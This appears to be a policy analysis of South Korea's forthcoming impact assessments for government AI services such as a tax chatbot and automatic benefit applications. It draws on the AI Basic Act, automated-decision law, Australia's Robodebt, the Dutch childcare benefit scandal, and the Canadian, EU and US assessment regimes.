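| Power to stop a service | The ministry's view on an exemption does not bind the body | What follows from a bad result |

ZDNet Korea reported in September that the ministry had promised a guideline on assessments by December 2026. On 10 November the ministry was still preparing to start the assessment scheme, according to the Electronic Times. The pilot of automatic benefit applications opened on 1 December, so if officials assessed it, they may have had to do so without the guideline.

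The exemption for secret work is understandable. The exemption for simple and repetitive matters is riskier, because a simple calculation can do great damage if a government repeats it hundreds of thousands of times, as Australia's did. A body that claims an exemption has to consult the minister, who could put pressure on it by objecting, but only if the public finds out about the disagreement.

The Assembly's research service also criticised the law for concentrating on the period before launch. A tax chatbot could pass its assessment in March and give wrong answers in July because a rule has changed. The Electronic Times reported that speakers at a Seoul forum in October called for monitoring after launch. The guideline could require a new assessment whenever an agency changes the language model, adds a source of personal data or extends a service to a new group of people.

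The law requires the heads of public bodies to ensure that the data they use to train AI are of "adequate" quality, but it neither defines the word nor authorises the ministry to set detailed rules. If a city's records leave out many tenants, a model trained on those records may work badly for tenants, and the city could still call the data adequate.

### What an assessment might ask

The best indication of what a Korean assessment could contain is a tool published in 2024 by the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body that investigates rights violations. The tool has 72 questions in four stages: planning, analysis, improvement and remedy, and disclosure and follow-up. The commission recommended that public bodies use it for all the AI they develop or use, but cannot compel them to. The ministry has not announced whether its guideline will use the same questions.

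The government has promised least on disclosure, the last stage. A new rule requires 1,091 public institutions, including ministries, local governments and education offices, to publish a list of their AI services at the end of each year. The lists must include the names of the models and how the institutions introduced and run each one. The first lists are due in December 2026.

This largely answers the complaint by Chang and colleagues that nobody kept a complete list of public-sector AI. But a list can show that a city has a welfare chatbot without showing whether anybody tested it. The ministry could add a column that links to each system's assessment or gives the reason for its exemption. That would take little work and would probably discourage bodies from exempting themselves too easily.

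### Two sets of ethical rules

The government also issued two ethics documents with similar names in 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced national AI ethics principles on 24 August, the day before the cabinet heard the strategy. These principles apply to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI and are based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, according to 정 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*.

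The principles start from human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity, and include privacy, fairness and transparency. Accountability became a separate principle only after the first draft drew 116 written comments (최, 2026, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*). The principles are not binding, and Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, said that "there are no sanctions for not following them" (Lee, 2026, *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*).

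The Ministry of the Interior and Safety had a draft of its AI ethics standard for public bodies in August and finalised it on 1 October. 김 at Newspim reported that people must keep the final judgement and responsibility when an agency uses AI to select welfare recipients, issue permits or predict risks. The new law requires the government to have such a standard, and the ministry also wants each body to write its own ethics policy. None of the reports mentions a penalty for ignoring the standard.

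A design guideline that the ministry sent to public bodies on 25 November is much easier to check. It applies first to services that people talk to. Under the guideline, a chatbot must tell people it is an AI, explain why it needs personal information and show its sources. People who don't want to use AI must be able to reach a counsellor or use another route.

The guideline has 99 detailed requirements, 80 of them mandatory, and a 148-item checklist, according to ZDNet Korea. The ministry plans to add rules on keyboard use and button descriptions, which are especially important to blind users, by February 2027. An outsider could test most of this in an afternoon. But a chatbot could pass every item and still give the wrong filing deadline, so its answers need to be tested separately.

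### When the AI Basic Act applies

The AI Basic Act has its own rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains the test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on iNews24. The system must be used in one of ten listed areas, which include hiring, loans, health care and decisions by state bodies about public services. The possible harm must also be serious, given how many people it could affect, how often it could happen and how much a person really intervenes.

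A person's signature isn't enough to avoid the test. Lee argues that if an official always accepts the AI's ranking of applicants, the name on the approval form hardly shows that a person made the decision. Software that corrects spelling in applications is different because it doesn't determine who succeeds.

Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, prepare to explain the main criteria behind its results, protect users and publish a contact for the person who supervises it. But the act only requires them to make an effort to assess its effects on basic rights. State bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been through an assessment. Providers can be fined up to 30 million won for some breaches, such as defying an order to correct a violation, but not directly for skipping the assessment. The government has also promised a grace period of at least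 a year before it imposes fines.

Lawyers still disagree about who has which duties. Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said in November that the act left this unclear, ZDNet Korea reported. Kang also said the act lacked procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself and causes harm. This will matter more for an assistant that submits applications than for one that only answers questions.

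Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act. One, from the ruling-party lawmaker Chae Hyun-il, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI and to control which systems the AI can access, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. That could prevent data leaks but would not test whether a system treats people fairly.

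### Decisions without a person

Two other laws limit fully automated decisions. One is the General Act on Public Administration. Under Article 20, an agency may issue such a decision only where another act allows it, and never where the agency has discretion. A computer could therefore calculate a fixed fee if an act permitted it, but could not decide alone whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

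Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people ask companies and others that process their data to explain a fully automated decision, and in some cases refuse one that seriously affects them. But it excludes automated decisions that agencies issue under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration, so a person could have a clearer right to an explanation from a bank than from a city.

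Both provisions also depend on the words "fully automated". If an official spends five seconds approving each AI recommendation, the agency can argue that a person decided. The law would be much harder to evade if agencies had to record how long officials spent on each case and how often they rejected the AI's recommendation. These records would reveal officials who probably aren't reviewing the recommendations, such as one who has approved 2,000 without rejecting any.

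### What someone can demand

Suppose a pregnant woman has just moved to Incheon and agreed to automatic applications. The system applies for the city's transport money, but the city refuses because an old record shows her previous address. She can demand the reasons, ask to see her personal data and have the address corrected. She normally has 30 days to object to the city, and 90 days from learning of the refusal to start an administrative appeal or a court case.

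She has far fewer options if the system reads the old address and never applies for her. The city has made no decision, so she has nothing to appeal and nobody sends her a letter. She can still apply herself if she hears about the money in time. She can also complain to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission or the human rights commission, but both can generally only recommend a remedy. Compensation would be as difficult to get as it is for wrong advice from a chatbot.

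The AI Basic Act sets out a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation, as far as that is technically reasonable. It does not give the woman a form to fill in or a deadline for the answer. Kim In-tae of the Assembly's research service has recommended clear procedures for explanation, objection and human review when AI is used in important decisions. The Electronic Times reported that participants in an administrative law seminar on 1 September made a similar demand.

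Those procedures should cover cases in which the system does nothing. The benefits notifier could show each user which benefits it had ruled out and why. The woman would see "not resident in Incheon" and know what had gone wrong.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm one bad formula can do. The welfare agency compared people's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. When the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the system often divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

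Suppose a shop worker earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. She earned 26,000 dollars that year, or 1,000 a fortnight on average. The formula would make it look as if she had hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and the agency would demand benefits back from her.

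In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 721 million Australian dollars to some 373,000 people for 470,000 debts. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later heard from families who linked the debts to suicides. In 2023 the commission reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

Officials could have found the fault by testing the formula on old cases with known payslips, including those of people who worked only part of the year. They could also have stopped the scheme by answering honestly whether any law allowed it. A confidential self-assessment might have changed nothing, since some officials already had the legal advice. A published one would have let welfare lawyers challenge the answer before the letters went out.

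Robodebt used ordinary arithmetic rather than modern AI. A similar scheme in South Korea might therefore not count as "AI" for the assessment, or might qualify for the exemption for simple and repetitive work. The guideline should cover any automated system that decides what people receive or owe, however simple the software.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why those applications had scored high. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often could not get an answer.

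The authority could also demand the whole year's benefit back if a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or could not produce a document. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

An assessor could have caught the problem with nationality by comparing how often the model selected Dutch and foreign parents whose applications had the same faults. If the model selected 20 of every 1,000 Dutch parents in this comparison and 60 of every 1,000 foreign parents, the authority would have had to justify the difference or remove the nationality indicator. The authority would also have needed to review some applications at random, because staff who check only the cases a model selects cannot see what it misses.

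But that test would not have caught the repayment rule, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Officials also applied the rule to parents the model had never selected. Assessors therefore have to follow a case to its end and check what happens to a person after a mistake, including a small mistake by that person. Korean assessors should check this for the benefits notifier, whose records could also reveal overpayments.

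### Foreign rules

| | Trigger | Publication | Sanction | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | The completed assessment | Internal measures, no fines | Far fewer assessments than automated tools |
| European Union | A public body starts using certain high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | A summary in a public database, with exceptions for policing and migration | National penalties; each country decides whether to fine public bodies | None yet |
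| United States | AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects | A yearly inventory and summaries of waivers, but not the assessments | The agency must stop using the system | Many extensions under the earlier rules |

Canada's federal government has used a scored questionnaire since 2019. Officials answer questions about the decision, the data and the people affected, and the score puts the system in one of four levels. Outside experts must review any system above the lowest level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

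Officials can take 15% off a system's risk score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points. A system with a score of 58% would drop to about 49%, which moves it from the third level to the second and removes the requirement for a human decision. This rewards good preparation, but it also gives officials a reason to overstate their safeguards.

Canadian departments had published fewer than 30 assessments by 2024. That year, university researchers listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government. The gap suggests that a duty to publish is weak when outsiders cannot tell which systems are missing, though it does not prove widespread violations, because many of the tools would not have needed an assessment. Korea's yearly lists could help outsiders identify missing systems.

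The EU's assessment covers a narrower set of systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The authority must describe whom the system could harm, how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a regulator. EU lawmakers have postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether the rules work.

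The American rules, issued in April 2025, have the clearest sanction. Since April 2026, a federal agency has had to stop using a high-impact system that it has not tested and assessed, and people must have a way to appeal. But the agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The Korean exemption has the same weakness, because the person who decides works for the body that wants the system.

### The same questions for three Korean systems

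Officials should assess every system with the same basic questions, because if they choose their own, they will tend to pick ones that suit their project. The table applies five such questions to the tax chatbot, the automatic benefit applications and the planned sorting of citizens' proposals.

| Question | Tax chatbot | Automatic applications | Sorting of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst likely mistake? | A wrong deadline or deduction | No application for someone who qualifies | A summary that omits a minority's problem |
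| Who is most at risk? | People with unusual tax affairs and no accountant | People whose records are out of date | People who describe a rare problem |
| Would they notice? | Perhaps only when a penalty arrives | Probably not | Only if they can see how AI grouped their proposal |
| What should officials test? | Questions where an exception changes the answer | A random sample of people for whom the system did not apply | A random sample of the original texts |
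| When should they pause it? | When accuracy on a topic falls below its target | When too many people in the sample qualified | When the summaries keep missing serious problems |

Of the three systems, automatic applications are the most likely to count as high-impact under the AI Basic Act, because only they come close to a decision about public services. The chatbot gives information and the platform produces summaries, and neither decides anyone's rights. The new public-sector assessment is broader and could cover all three, unless the body in charge considers one of them minor.

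The chatbot could easily do the most damage overall. AI handled about a million consultations on the tax service's phone line in May 2024 alone, while the automatic applications cover only 19 local benefits. The guideline should therefore address the number of users as well as the legal effect of each answer.

The most useful test of automatic applications would take little work. Officials could randomly select 300 people for whom the system had not applied and check by hand whether any of them qualified. If none did, the true share who qualified would probably be below 1%. Officials should also check extra people who had recently moved or changed their name, since a random sample of 300 might include only a few of them.

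An assessment that looked only at privacy and legal rights would probably pass the platform even if the software buried wheelchair users' complaints among proposals for more frequent buses. It therefore also needs to check whose views the summaries leave out.

### Protection or paperwork?

Civil society groups pressed for rights protection and remedies that people can use when the government presented its draft ethics principles in August, ZDNet Korea reported. Their case for binding, published assessments is strong. An agency that has announced a launch date has a strong incentive to assess itself favorably, and Robodebt showed that officials can carry on despite a clear legal warning. Assessments need to be published so that outsiders can challenge them.

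Industry groups worry about the burden of impact assessments. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, listed the assessment requirements among its serious concerns about the draft rules for the AI Basic Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that duties such as labelling AI as high-impact would add administrative work without making companies more accountable. CCIA's members would have to do some of that work. Both criticisms concern a law aimed mainly at companies, but a government can also complete the paperwork without becoming more accountable.

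The workload could also be large. If each of the 1,091 bodies had ten AI services and spent three working days on each assessment, the total would be about 33,000 days, or a year's work for roughly 150 officials. Most of that time would go on harmless tools, such as software that takes meeting minutes. Delay can hurt people too. A family that would have received a birth grant automatically in March may miss it if the assessment takes until June.

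These objections are good reasons to make most assessments short. A tool that drafts minutes could need only a one-page assessment, while a system that affects people's money, care or legal status would need a full one, with tests on real cases. Korean public bodies already have to have an approved outside organisation assess the privacy risks of their largest collections of personal data. The ministry could use a similar arrangement for the riskiest AI systems, so that the office that wants to launch a service doesn't assess it.

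These full assessments should normally be published, with security details removed. The ministry, or preferably a body that does not also promote government AI, should be able to pause a system that fails and reject exemptions. Without that power, an official could identify a Korean system like Robodebt in time to prevent harm but be unable to stop it.
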